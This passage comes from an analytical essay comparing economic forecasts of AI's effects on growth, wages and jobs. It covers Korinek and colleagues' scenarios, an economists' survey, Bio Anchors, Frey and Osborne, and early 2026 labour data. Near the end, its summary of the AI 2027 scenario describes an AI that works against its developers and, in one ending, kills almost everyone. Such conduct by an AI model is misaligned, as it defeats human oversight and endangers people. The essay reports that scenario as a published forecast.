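A model can also uncover the assumptions behind a forecast. In the rapid scenario, economists expect total factor productivity to grow by 2 percent a year up to 2030, about twice its recent rate. Over five years, the extra growth adds up to roughly 5 percent. Suppose AI could affect 80 percent of all work, with the gain per task of 0.80 that Korinek and colleagues use in their extreme scenario. With a labour share of 0.6, the one-line model gives

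0.05 = 0.6 × 0.8 × share of that work done with AI × 0.8

The share is 0.13, so people would use AI for about an eighth of the work it could do. This is low partly because AI reaches such a high level only towards the end of the five years. Anyone who still finds the figure implausibly low has a specific reason to expect faster growth than the economists do.

Experts' answers can expose gaps in models as well. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, displaced workers either find another job or remain unemployed, and unemployment reaches 11.9 percent. In the survey's rapid scenario, economists expect unemployment of only 6 percent in 2030, but also a large fall in labor force participation. They apparently expect many displaced workers to stop looking for work and so no longer count as unemployed. A model that doesn't let workers leave the labor force could predict job losses correctly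 and still get the unemployment rate wrong.

In the rapid scenario, the economists also expect manual and industrial jobs to shrink from 13 to 8 percent of the labour force by 2050, and care and service jobs to grow from 46 to 57 percent. Korinek and colleagues, whose model has no robots, group both kinds of work together. The survey suggests that a longer-term forecast should separate care work from factory work.

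Researchers could combine surveys with economic models by asking experts for a model's inputs, as Korinek and colleagues did with the public. This would produce an internally consistent forecast of the economy from each expert's answers and show which inputs cause the most disagreement. The same experts should also forecast GDP directly, since a large difference between an expert's forecast and the model's result would suggest that the model omits something or that the expert's reasoning contains a mistake.

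## Why forecasts for the same technology differ so widely

Published estimates of what AI will add to annual economic growth run from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points. Part of this range disappears once the estimates use the same units. The rest comes from different assumptions about AI and about how economies respond to it.

### Putting the estimates on a common footing

Some forecasters give a yearly rate, while others give the total gain after several years. The conversion is

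added growth per year = (1 + total gain)^(1/years) − 1

so a total gain of 7 percent over ten years is about 0.7 percentage points a year.

The next table applies this to several estimates already mentioned and to five sources not yet mentioned: the bank Goldman Sachs, the OECD, the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a policy research group at the University of Pennsylvania), Anton Korinek's 2024 work with Donghyun Suh, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Karger and colleagues summarise the OECD and Penn Wharton figures, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects several of the others. Where a forecast gives total growth, the last column subtracts the approximate growth expected without AI, which is 2 percent for rich countries and 3 percent for the world.

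| Estimate | As published | Place and period | Points added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | GDP 1.1–1.6% higher in total | US, ten years | 0.1–0.2 |
| Penn Wharton | GDP 1.5% higher in total | US, by 2035 | 0.15 |
| OECD | Labour productivity growth 0.4–1.3 points higher each year | Countries most exposed to AI, ten years | 0.4–1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs | GDP 7% higher in total | World, ten years | 0.7 |
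| Goldman Sachs | Labour productivity growth 1.5 points higher each year | US, ten years | 1.5 |
| Surveyed economists, rapid AI progress | Growth of 3.3% a year | US, 2025–29 | 1.3 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | GDP 8.3% higher in total | US, 2025–29 | 1.6 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | GDP 32.4% higher in total | US, 2025–29 | 5.9 |
| Korinek and Suh | Growth of 18% a year | Rich economy, as AI takes over all work | 16 |
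| Epoch AI, default run | Growth of 23% in one year | World, 2027 | 20 |
| Aschenbrenner | Growth of 30% a year or more | World, around 2030 | 27 or more |

The rows are still not fully comparable. The low estimates are averages over a decade, while the highest describe a single year or the fastest phase of growth. The extreme scenario adds 5.9 points a year on average but more than 13 points in its last year. The two Goldman Sachs figures also look inconsistent, but only because they cover different places and measures. An extra 1.5 points a year for ten years would come to 16 percent, more than twice the bank's figure for world GDP.

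Some published comparisons mistake a one-time increase in GDP for an increase in annual growth. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Environmental Quality through Technical Change* (2024) starts from the consultancy McKinsey's estimate that AI could add $2.6 to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. The midpoint, $3.5 trillion, is 3.32 percent of world GDP. The paper counts this as 3.32 percent of extra growth every year, or 33.2 percent over a decade. But an extra $3.5 trillion every year makes the economy 3.3 percent larger only once. Spread over ten years, that increase adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, a tenth of the paper's figure.

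### Where the spread comes from

Forecasters differ most in how much work they expect AI to do. Acemoglu estimates that AI will do less than 5 percent of all work after ten years, while in Korinek and Suh's simulation it eventually does all of it. Acemoglu expects AI to save less on hard tasks, such as diagnosing a cough. According to AI Frontiers, Korinek sees task difficulty as a continuous range, with AI handling harder tasks as developers add computing power and data.

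Wages are a weaker test of these forecasts than AI Frontiers suggests. It says Acemoglu is right if copywriters' pay falls while nurses, teachers and tradespeople remain well paid. But in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI transforms the economy and wages still follow a similar pattern, falling in office-type work and rising by a third in occupations such as construction.

A forecast can depend as much on the adoption of AI as on its abilities. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same 2023 exposure ratings as Acemoglu, yet they estimated that AI would raise productivity growth by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, at least seven times his figure. Their result depends on how widely firms use AI and how much of the exposed work is worth automating. A hospital that wants AI to read scans, for example, has to deal with device regulation, malpractice liability and insurers'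 payment rules. Delay lowers the yearly figure even if the eventual gain is the same. A 7 percent gain adds 1.4 points a year if it takes five years and 0.3 if it takes twenty.

Producing existing goods more cheaply raises output once, and then growth returns to normal. Growth can stay in double digits only if something essential to production keeps expanding quickly. In Epoch AI's model, this is the workforce of machines, and in models of explosive growth, it is research. Most of the low estimates include neither effect.

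How easily one task can replace another hardly affects the low estimates but greatly affects the high ones. The table uses the earlier example of an economy without machines, in which AI makes some tasks free and people move to the rest. It shows the maximum rise in output for the elasticities of substitution used by Jones and Tonetti (0.3), Korinek and colleagues (0.5) and Epoch AI (0.61).

| Share of tasks AI makes free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.61 |
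|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.08 times | 1.11 times | 1.14 times |
| 50% | 2.7 times | 4 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 27 times | 100 times | 367 times |

Two economists who expect AI to do 5 percent of tasks can therefore disagree about the elasticity and still make similar forecasts. If both came to expect near-human-level AI, their forecasts would differ widely, even though their views on economics had not changed.

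### Growth of 3.5 percent or 15 percent

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect growth of 3.5 percent a year under rapid AI progress, while growth reaches 15.4 percent in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. The first figure is an average for 2045–49, and the second covers only the twelve months up to the start of 2030. For 2025–29, the economists forecast 3.3 percent a year, and the extreme scenario averages nearly 8 percent.

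Different assumptions about what AI can do don't explain the remaining gap, because the economists were asked to imagine the more capable AI. Their rapid scenario includes robots that can help in any home or factory, whereas AI in the extreme scenario can affect only half of all work, none of it physical. If both forecasts assumed the same AI capabilities, the gap would probably be wider.

The GDP forecasts differ because of both productivity and investment. The surveyed economists' forecasts imply that by 2030 total factor productivity would be about 5 percent higher, and GDP about 6.5 percent higher, than on the path without AI that Korinek and colleagues assume. In the extreme scenario, productivity is 13.4 percent higher and GDP 32.4 percent higher. The productivity gain is 2.6 times as large, but the GDP gain is five times as large. The additional factor of about two comes from investment,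 since the extreme scenario has 56 percent more capital.

Slow adoption helps explain the economists' caution about 2030. It explains less of their caution about 2045–49, because in the rapid scenario they expect people to use generative AI for 62 percent of working hours by 2050, compared with 24 percent in 2030. Either they think AI adds little to each hour of work, expect severe bottlenecks, or believe the fastest growth will already be over. The survey cannot rule out the last possibility, because it asked about 2025–29 and 2045–49, and Karger and colleagues filled in the years between with a straight line, which would miss a boom in the 2030s.

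Assumptions about AI matter more in other comparisons. Putting the extreme scenario's values into Acemoglu's formula raises his estimated productivity gain about twentyfold. The larger share of work that AI can affect and the larger saving on each task together account for a factor of 7.4, and wider adoption accounts for a further factor of 2.6. Researchers who publish forecasts make their own assumptions about both AI and economics, whereas the survey gave all respondents the same descriptions of AI.

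This difference is easy to lose in summaries of the survey. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a statement that 5.2 percent of the variance comes from disagreement about AI capabilities. That figure matches the survey's result for GDP growth in 2030, but nearly all of it reflects each economist's own uncertainty about the pace of AI.

### When past behaviour is a poor guide

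In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas published an argument now known as the Lucas critique. Economists estimate parameters from how people behaved under past conditions. If conditions change, people may behave differently, so the old estimates can fail when forecasters use them to predict the effects of the change.

The standard example is inflation. For years, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, so governments seemed able to permanently reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But once workers and firms expected the higher inflation, they allowed for it in wages and prices, and the benefit disappeared. Lucas was writing about changes in government policy, but a drastic change in technology raises the same problem.

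Korinek and colleagues face it when they estimate how easily people change occupation. In US data from 2010–19, 19 percent of job-finders who had worked in cognitive occupations moved to other work, and 11 percent moved in the opposite direction. The odds of moving were therefore 19/81, or 0.23, one way and 11/89, or 0.12, the other. Multiplying the odds cancels out the effect of one group hiring faster than the other, and the square root of the product gives the parameter:

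√(0.23 × 0.12) ≈ 0.17

The figure that searching in the other group is 17 percent as effective as searching in one's own comes from 2010–19 data, when most of the people studied could still find work in their old occupation. A programmer who took another programming job in 2015 may have been able to become an electrician but had no reason to. If programming jobs disappeared, more programmers would retrain or accept lower pay, and the figure could rise. Korinek and colleagues allow only for a fall, because many people would be competing for the same openings. They may be right, but the 2010–19 data cannot confirm it.

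The rate at which new tasks appear is even less likely to stay constant. Relative to automation, it had already halved before modern AI. In the past, only people could do the new tasks that firms created. Near-human-level AI would remove that advantage, although lower wages would give firms more reason to find new uses for workers. The assumed rate has a large effect on the forecast. In the extreme scenario, where no new tasks appear, workers receive 45 percent of income. If one new task appeared for every two that AI automates, they would receive about 55 percent under the same equations.

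Forecasters need old data, because without it they would have to guess. But they can reduce the problem by choosing parameters that depend less on circumstances. For instance, the time it takes to train an electrician is likely to change less than the number of office workers who choose to become one.

### What sensitivity analysis can reveal

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs and recording how much the results change. Korinek and colleagues do this for the elasticity of capital supply, the percentage by which capital grows when its return rises by 1 percent. These are their results for the extreme scenario, with GDP and wages measured relative to an economy without AI.

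| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 (main version) | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Average wage | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Labour share | 41.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |

The labour share falls well below its starting value of 60 percent in every column, so that result does not depend on this parameter. Whether the average wage rises or falls does depend on it. In the substantial scenario, an approximate formula in the paper implies that the average wage rises only if the elasticity is above about 1.3. Anyone forecasting AI's effect on wages therefore has good reason to study how quickly investors can supply capital.

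Changing one input at a time can miss harmful combinations, so Korinek and colleagues also tested a mixture of two scenarios. A more serious limitation of sensitivity analysis is that it varies the numbers in a model but not its equations. In Korinek and colleagues' model, new ideas do not improve AI, so no choice of inputs would produce the explosive growth that Davidson and colleagues find.

Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which equations to use. Researchers can explore it by giving several models the same assumptions about AI and comparing the results, as climate scientists routinely do with climate models. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups test influential AI models as thoroughly as others test climate and economic models. Even this would miss any mistake that all the models share.

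### Bio Anchors and one wrong input

A single input can badly distort a forecast, as one forecast of when AI would arrive shows. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published a model called Bio Anchors. She estimated the computation needed to train human-level AI, using reference points such as the human brain and all of animal evolution. She then estimated how fast effective compute was growing and calculated when it would reach that amount. Her median date was around 2050.

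Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that Cotra's forecast was too late because she underestimated algorithmic progress and left out the trend towards longer training runs. She assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the later estimate was 200 percent. She was roughly right about spending on AI and the price of computing. Overall, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

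Suppose human-level AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of the best system in 2020, about the same gap as in the model. At constant growth rates, the wait would be as follows.

| Assumption about algorithms | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| 30% better each year, as Cotra assumed | 3.6 times | 22 |
| 200% better each year, other inputs unchanged | 8.3 times | 13 |
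| 200% better each year, other inputs also corrected | 10.7 times | 12 |

Correcting that one input removes nine of the ten years of error. By comparison, if human-level AI needed ten times as much computation as Cotra thought, it would arrive less than two years later, even at the slowest growth rate. Critics had focused on her strange biological reference points, which turned out to matter much less.

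Tom Davidson's 2023 model used similar growth rates and added AI that speeds up research, which brought the median date forward to 2043. When John Crox put updated figures into Davidson's model in 2025, the date moved to 2030. The 2030 date reflects both the updated figures and the change of model, though it is sometimes treated as a corrected Bio Anchors forecast.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of six image-recognition systems. The study found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68 percent a year. She lowered that rate because she expected slower progress on harder problems, but progress was faster on hard problems, where researchers had more left to improve. Even the study's original rate was far too low, and using it would have shortened the wait in the table only from 22 years to 18.

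Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and she let readers change the inputs. She still gave a probability of less than 10 percent to a date as early as today's typical forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher who reviewed the model two years later, objected that it used single values for algorithmic progress and the price of computing instead of ranges. Ranges would have helped only if they were wide enough. Testing rates of algorithmic progress from 20 to 60 percent a year would have shown that the input mattered but would still have missed the true value.

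A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that if Cotra had used a better figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted another input until the date sounded reasonable again. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, found this less likely after looking into the evidence, because she had almost no other research on algorithms to choose from. The reader replied that when Cotra later revised her forecast to an earlier date, she listed about five changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, so she had plenty of inputs to adjust. Sensitivity analysis cannot settle this dispute. Forecasters could reduce such suspicion by publishing and justifying their inputs before they calculate the result.

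## How earlier forecasts turned out

The error in Bio Anchors took a few years to become obvious. Forecasts of what computers will do to jobs go back much further and can be checked against decades of employment records. The early ones did badly. When offices first installed computers, forecasters often predicted that the machines would displace many clerical workers. Instead, the number of clerical workers in the United States rose from about 10 million in 1960 to more than 18 million in 1980, and their share of total employment rose from 15 to 19 percent (Riche 1982).

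### Automation in an input-output model

In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), Leontief and Duchin tried to calculate the effect industry by industry. Wassily Leontief had won the Nobel prize in economics for input-output analysis, which tracks what each industry buys from every other. In its simplest form, the model has two equations:

x = A × x + d

e = L × x

Here x is the output of each industry, and A is a table of how much each industry needs from every other to produce one unit. Final demand, d, is what remains for households, governments, investors and foreign customers. L is the number of workers each industry needs in each occupation per unit of output, so e is employment by occupation. New technology changes the numbers in A and L, which economists call coefficients. For example, an office with word processors buys more electronics and needs fewer typists.

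Leontief and Duchin assumed that word processors would affect all of a typist's work, save 80 percent of the labour, and reach 70 percent of typists by 1990. The same amount of typing would then need

1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44

times as many typists. They assumed that about a quarter of secretaries typed full time and the rest typed for a fifth of the day, which works out at a saving of 22 percent. The figure of 80 percent came from a trade magazine and was the most optimistic they cited. Another of their sources had found a saving of 20 percent, which would have left 86 percent of the typists in work.

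They ran one version with no new technology after 1980 and two in which computers spread at different speeds. In a fourth version, they reduced demand to what the available workers could produce. The table compares that version with official employment counts.

| Occupation | Projected change, 1982–95 | Actual change, 1984–95 |
|---|---|---|
| All | +34% | +22% |
| Professionals | +59% | +36% |
| Managers | +11% | +33% |
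| Clerical workers | −1% | +21% |
| Bank tellers | −18% | +10% |
| Farmers and farm workers | +46% | −1% |

The periods and occupational categories differ a little, so only the large gaps mean much. The gap for clerical workers is probably larger than it looks, because the projection includes cashiers, a fast-growing occupation that the official count puts under sales.

The clerical forecast failed partly because the model had no prices, so cheaper typing could not lead to more typing. Leontief and Duchin expected any extra work to be temporary, but people with word processors wanted more drafts, more form letters and more frequently updated reports. The farm forecast failed because the model allowed no productivity gains except those from computers, which did little for farm work. It could therefore meet the growing demand for food only by adding farm workers, which nobody believed would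 happen.

Their overall conclusion was more accurate. They expected no dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the transition went smoothly, and US unemployment that year was about 4 percent.

Leontief and Duchin were also right that office technology would reduce the need for typists, but the decline came much later than they predicted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the United States would gain 385,000 secretaries between 1988 and 2000, not counting legal and medical ones. Instead, the number fell by 59,000. The bureau said that office technology had made secretaries more productive and that managers had begun to do more of their own routine office work. Between 1999 and 2018, the number of word processors and typists fell by 80 percent.

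### Official projections against a simple rule

A forecast that looks accurate may still be no better than a crude guess. *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections* (Alpert and Auyer, 2003) checked the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for nine broad groups of occupations. The Bureau got the direction of change right for eight of them, and its average error was 5.9 percent of actual employment in 2000.

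If the Bureau had made the same forecast of total employment, an increase of 15.3 percent, and assumed that every group would grow at that rate, the average error would have been 6.7 percent. Years of research on individual occupations therefore improved the result only slightly.

The research improved the forecast for six groups, including managers, technicians and service workers, but made it worse for clerical workers, farm workers, and the group of machine operators and labourers. The Bureau expected this last group to grow by 1 percent, but it grew by nearly 14 percent. Alpert and Auyer attribute the miss mainly to overestimating how much automation would reduce the demand for workers.

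### The 47 percent

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published *The Future of Employment* in 2013. They produced their famous estimate as follows:

1. They took 702 US occupations, and with a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 of them as fully automatable or not.
2. They described every occupation by nine features that they thought would be hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion.
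3. They trained a statistical model on the 70 labelled occupations and used it to estimate a probability of automation for all 702.
4. They called a probability above 0.7 "high risk". Occupations above that line employed 47 percent of US workers.

The results depend on the 70 labels, which were opinions, and the 0.7 cutoff is a convention. Frey and Osborne claimed less than many people remember. They estimated which jobs machines could technically do, perhaps within a decade or two. They did not forecast how many jobs would disappear, and they left out wages, the cost of the machines, regulation and any new tasks for workers.

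In a 2022 review for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel often treats the 47 percent as a forecast of job losses over twenty years. Such losses would require a drastic break with the past. An occupation that shrinks by 25 percent per decade loses 44 percent of its jobs in two decades. Between 1999 and 2018, occupations that shrank at least that fast accounted for only 9 percent of the jobs that existed in 1999.

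Handel then examined 27 occupations that well-known writing on automation had used as examples of jobs at risk. This set differs from Frey and Osborne's full list of high-risk occupations. The table shows some of the 27, with the change in employment the Bureau had projected.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% |
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% |
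| Ticket agents | +8% | −21% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +13% | +9% |
| Customer service representatives | +18% | +32% |
| Interpreters and translators | +22% | +49% |
| All 27 occupations | +7.8% | +7.5% |
| All US jobs | +10.1% | +6.6% |

As a group, the occupations said to be doomed grew slightly faster than other jobs. The Bureau's projection for the group was almost exactly right, but only because large errors cancelled out. Its projections for individual occupations missed by an average of 15 percentage points. A government could have relied on these figures to plan its total retraining budget, but they were too inaccurate for a student to rely on when choosing a career.

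Even when an occupation declined as predicted, the cause was often different from the one forecast. Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 99 percent probability of automation, the highest in their study, but the Bureau's researchers attribute most of the decline in telemarketing jobs to "do not call" lists and caller ID. They attribute the decline in programmers mostly to offshoring. Many people who write software also now have job titles other than programmer, and the number of software engineers working on applications rose by 83 percent in the same decade.

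Occupations can also survive the automation of a prominent task. Shops have sold robot vacuum cleaners since 2002, yet the number of maids and housekeepers barely changed between 2008 and 2018. The number of radiologists kept rising as software became good at reading images, from about 28,000 in 2000 to 37,000 in 2019. This may be because radiologists do much more than read images. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton was very pessimistic about radiology jobs over the next five to ten years.

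Handel presents strong evidence against forecasts of large job losses by 2018, but it is weaker evidence against forecasts that run into the 2030s. He also cites the Bureau's projections to 2029, which show only gradual change, but these are forecasts too, so they cannot refute other forecasts.

Frey and Osborne's probabilities also rank occupations. They gave restaurant cooks a 96 percent probability of automation, mathematicians 5 percent and developers of software applications 4 percent, because they assumed that originality would protect an occupation. As of late 2026, AI proves important theorems and writes much of the world's new software, while Massenkoff and McCrory find that cooks have zero observed exposure. Frey and Osborne's total may yet prove about right, but their ranking would have badly misled anyone who used it to choose a safe career.

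### Twenty years of automation in 832 kinds of job

In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2019), Keller Scholl and Robin Hanson looked for signs of an automation revolution in 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 kinds of US job were between 1999 and 2019. If a new kind of technology had been taking over, automation should have increased, or the kinds of jobs being automated should have changed.

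A job's pay, the number of people employed in it, and two published measures of its vulnerability to future automation together explained about 15 percent of the variation in automation levels between jobs. The best 25 job features in the O*NET database explained about 55 percent, and adding the vulnerability measures to them improved the predictions little. The strongest predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of work, and another was how important it is to repeat the same tasks. Both features are more typical of traditional factory work than of work involving AI.

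The same job features predicted automation in 1999 and 2019. Hanson explains in Overcoming Bias' *Automation* that the average reported level of automation did not change significantly either. Yet jobs did become more suitable for automation, and judging by the earlier relationship, this should have raised automation by about a third of a standard deviation across jobs. One possible explanation is that experts' standards drifted, so that a job they called "highly automated" in 1999 seemed ordinary by 2019. In that case, automation may have increased a great deal without showing up in the reports.

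Scholl and Hanson also tested whether pay or employment fell in jobs after they became more automated, and found no such pattern. Only one of the six relationships they estimated was statistically significant, and it suggested that employment rises with automation. They concluded from this that workers have "little to fear" even if an automation revolution comes.

That conclusion goes too far. There were fewer than two reports per kind of job, so many of the measured changes must rest on a comparison of two ratings, possibly by different experts. Random error in such a measure makes its apparent effect too small:

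estimated effect = true effect × real variation / (real variation + random variation)

If disagreement between experts caused as much variation as real changes in automation did, the estimated effect would be half the true one. A small effect could easily go undetected.

The study's main limitation, which better data would not have fixed, is that it covers a period when machines took over only some of the tasks in most jobs. Workers could spend more time on the remaining tasks, and lower prices often brought in more customers. Both responses become weaker as AI approaches the ability to do the whole job. The study is good evidence that people who announced a revolution in the 2010s were wrong, but it provides little evidence about AI that can write software or do legal research, because hardly any of the 832 jobs had been affected by such technology by 2019. In a May 2025 note to *No Recent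 Automation Revolution* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that five more years of data do not change the results much. Those years include the first chatbots, but not the agents of 2026 that can work on a task for hours.

### Assumed and actual capabilities

Recent forecasts mostly concern 2030 or later, but some of their assumptions about AI can already be compared with the AI of late 2026. In software and mathematics, the cautious assumptions look much too low. By 2026, agents had gone beyond the mildest Threshold 2030 scenario, in which AI still waits for instructions. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math describes how dozens of agents, directed by its staff, took 24 days to turn a human proof of about 15,000 pages into a form that a computer could check. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave only a 14 percent chance to the survey's rapid scenario,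 which includes similar automated research.

Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI, however, because a computer can check every step. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a more practical test, measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept a change written by AI. The best score in Anthropic's comparison that November was 49 percent. That is roughly the level in the survey's slow scenario for one-day programming jobs in 2030, though the tasks differ.

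Outside software, progress is less even. The best AI completed about 16 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index in July 2026, and household robots are still far from common. Reliability is also a problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested models on questions that people find easy. The five best models each answered at least 96 percent correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86 percent when a question counted only if the model got it right every time, including in slightly altered versions. The lower figure matters more to an employer who wants to stop checking the work.

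AI in 2026 is ahead of the slow scenario in programming and close to the rapid one in parts of mathematics, but behind both in housework, so no single scenario fits. Forecasters who describe AI by one overall level will find it hard to tell which scenario has come true, and so which conditional forecasts to check.

### Jobs and productivity in 2026

Evidence about employment is mixed. In the United States, new claims for unemployment benefits were at a record low in early November, which is hard to reconcile with a wave of layoffs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also found no widespread displacement, but they did find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

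These findings are compatible. If people of that age hold 5 percent of the exposed jobs, a 19 percent shortfall among them is about 1 percent of all employment in those jobs. Firms can also reduce their staff by hiring fewer beginners, and someone who has never had a job usually cannot claim unemployment benefit.

In France, too, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in the total number of people employed, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026).

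Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). A weak economy can reduce youth hiring in all kinds of jobs. If youth hiring fell by 10 percent in exposed jobs and by 8 percent in the rest, a researcher who looked only at the exposed jobs would blame AI for the whole 10 percent, when it probably caused about 2 points. The American and French studies compare exposed jobs with others, so a generally weak economy cannot fully explain their results. But exposed jobs differ in other ways too. Many are in technology companies, which hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose.

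Productivity figures are even less informative so far. US output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and has grown somewhat faster since. The one-line model's gain of about 0.3 percent by mid-2026, spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared, is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Productivity growth ordinarily varies by much more than that, and output per hour fell in 2022. The labour share is at a record low, which is consistent with forecasts that AI will replace workers, but it had been declining for decades before people began using chatbots at work.

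### What the evidence can already count against

The one-line model can also show when economic data should begin to distinguish the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. The next table gives the rise in productivity due to AI. It assumes that adoption follows a logistic curve from its 2026 value to each scenario's 2030 value, while the share of work that AI can affect and the gain per task change linearly.

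| End of year | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 2027 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| 2028 | 0.6% | 1.8% | 6.7% |
| 2029 | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |

The modest and extreme scenarios differ by less than half a percent of output at the end of 2026, and statisticians often revise their output estimates by that much. The 2026 figures therefore cannot rule out any of the three scenarios or Acemoglu's forecast. They also cannot yet rule out the forecasts of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, because those are averages for 2025–29 and most of the growth could come at the end of that period.

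Forecasts of mass unemployment by 2026 were wrong, as were forecasts that AI would remain a passive assistant until 2030. Predictions of small economic effects that depend on the second assumption have lost part of their support. Epoch AI's default run did not match actual investment, which was far below the planner's figure for 2025. That mismatch does not test whether spending at the planner's level would have produced the predicted growth.

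The same difficulty will arise in 2030. If the economy grows slowly, the extreme scenario's economics may be wrong, or AI may have been less capable or less widely used than the scenario assumed. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to repeatedly measure the share of work AI can affect, the share people use it for and the gain per task, with the same methods each time. Otherwise, forecasters can blame a wrong GDP forecast on an input nobody measured.

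## Presenting forecasts to specialists and to the public

Readers can hold a forecaster to an assumption only if the forecaster publishes it in a form they can use. Specialists need the equations, the source of every parameter, and the code, so that they can rerun the calculation and look for mistakes. Most other people will never run a model, so they need a clear picture of the outcome and some idea of how certain it is. Forecasters mostly use three forms, each of which leaves out different things.

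| Form | What readers can see | What they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Technical paper | Equations, sources of parameters, results with other values | What life would be like if the forecast came true |
| Interactive model | How the result changes with a few assumptions | The assumptions they cannot change; how likely any setting is |
| Narrative | The order of events; how technology, politics and business affect each other | All the other ways each step could have gone |

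Specialists can use a forecast's equations to improve it, as they did with the technical paper by Korinek and colleagues. Anthropic reports that eighteen outside economists commented on a draft. Several pointed out that AI may raise the return on capital, and several that wages in exposed occupations may diverge from wages elsewhere. The paper now includes both effects, which produce two of its main results, the falling labour share and the split between office workers and everyone else. The reviewers disagreed about how seriously to take the scenarios. Some saw the extreme one as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data.

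### One setting in Anthropic's explorer

The public version of the same model begins with the example of a nurse. AI cannot bathe a patient, but it can help draft discharge instructions and may record vital signs by itself. It may also create a new task for the nurse, such as checking how well an AI sorts incoming patients. Users then answer the five questions about AI and the job market that Korinek and colleagues asked the public.

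In the substantial scenario, AI could do about half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly by itself, though people still do most of that work without it. A user whose answers match this scenario sees a GDP of $36.3 trillion, of which workers receive 56 percent. Another chart shows that out of every 1,000 workers in 2026, 622 do knowledge work. By 2030, AI has displaced 25 of those 622, of whom 18 have moved to another kind of occupation and 7 still need to. Most people will find these counts easier to picture than an unemployment rate of 4.6 percent.

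Some of the simplifications are less accurate. Anthropic describes growth in the substantial scenario as twice the normal rate. That fits the average from mid-2026 onward, but by the last year growth is 5.4 percent, nearly three times the normal rate. For the extreme scenario, Anthropic explains that growth of 15 percent doubles the economy every 4.5 years. The model reaches that rate only at the very end of its run in 2030, when the economy is a third larger than it would have been without AI. A reader could easily expect the economy to double, although the model doesn't calculate that outcome.

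The five questions also leave out the supply of capital and the speed at which wages adjust, even though both have large effects on the results. Epoch AI's online version of GATE lets users set many more parameters, including the amount of computation needed for full automation. This suits specialists, but most other users would have no basis for choosing between 10^33 and 10^41 operations.

News coverage simplifies further. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gave the results of all three scenarios and quoted Peter McCrory, one of the economists, who said AI's effects were "not like an inexorable march". The headline of Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) mentioned only the extreme scenario. The word "could" makes the headline accurate but doesn't indicate how likely that scenario is, a question Korinek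 and colleagues left open. Only about 10 percent of the Americans they surveyed gave answers in line with the extreme scenario.

### How a team wrote AI 2027

The best-known narrative forecast is *AI 2027* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a small team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Like Hanson's *The Age of Em*, it is meant for general readers as well as specialists, but it tells a story with dates. A fictional US company called OpenBrain automates its programming in early 2027 and then its research. By the end of the year its AI far surpasses people at every cognitive task. China steals one of the company's models and stays close behind in the race. When staff find signs that the AI is working against them, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they keep racing, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other they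 switch to a safer design and keep control.

The AI 2027 team wrote its scenario one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded it and started again. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, similar to RAND's, and on comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

AI 2027 co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team forecast computing power early and used those forecasts directly in the story. Its detailed timing forecasts came later and changed the plot much less, partly because moving events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. A narrative is harder to update than a model because changing one date means reworking everything that follows from it. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication,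 but the story kept its original date.

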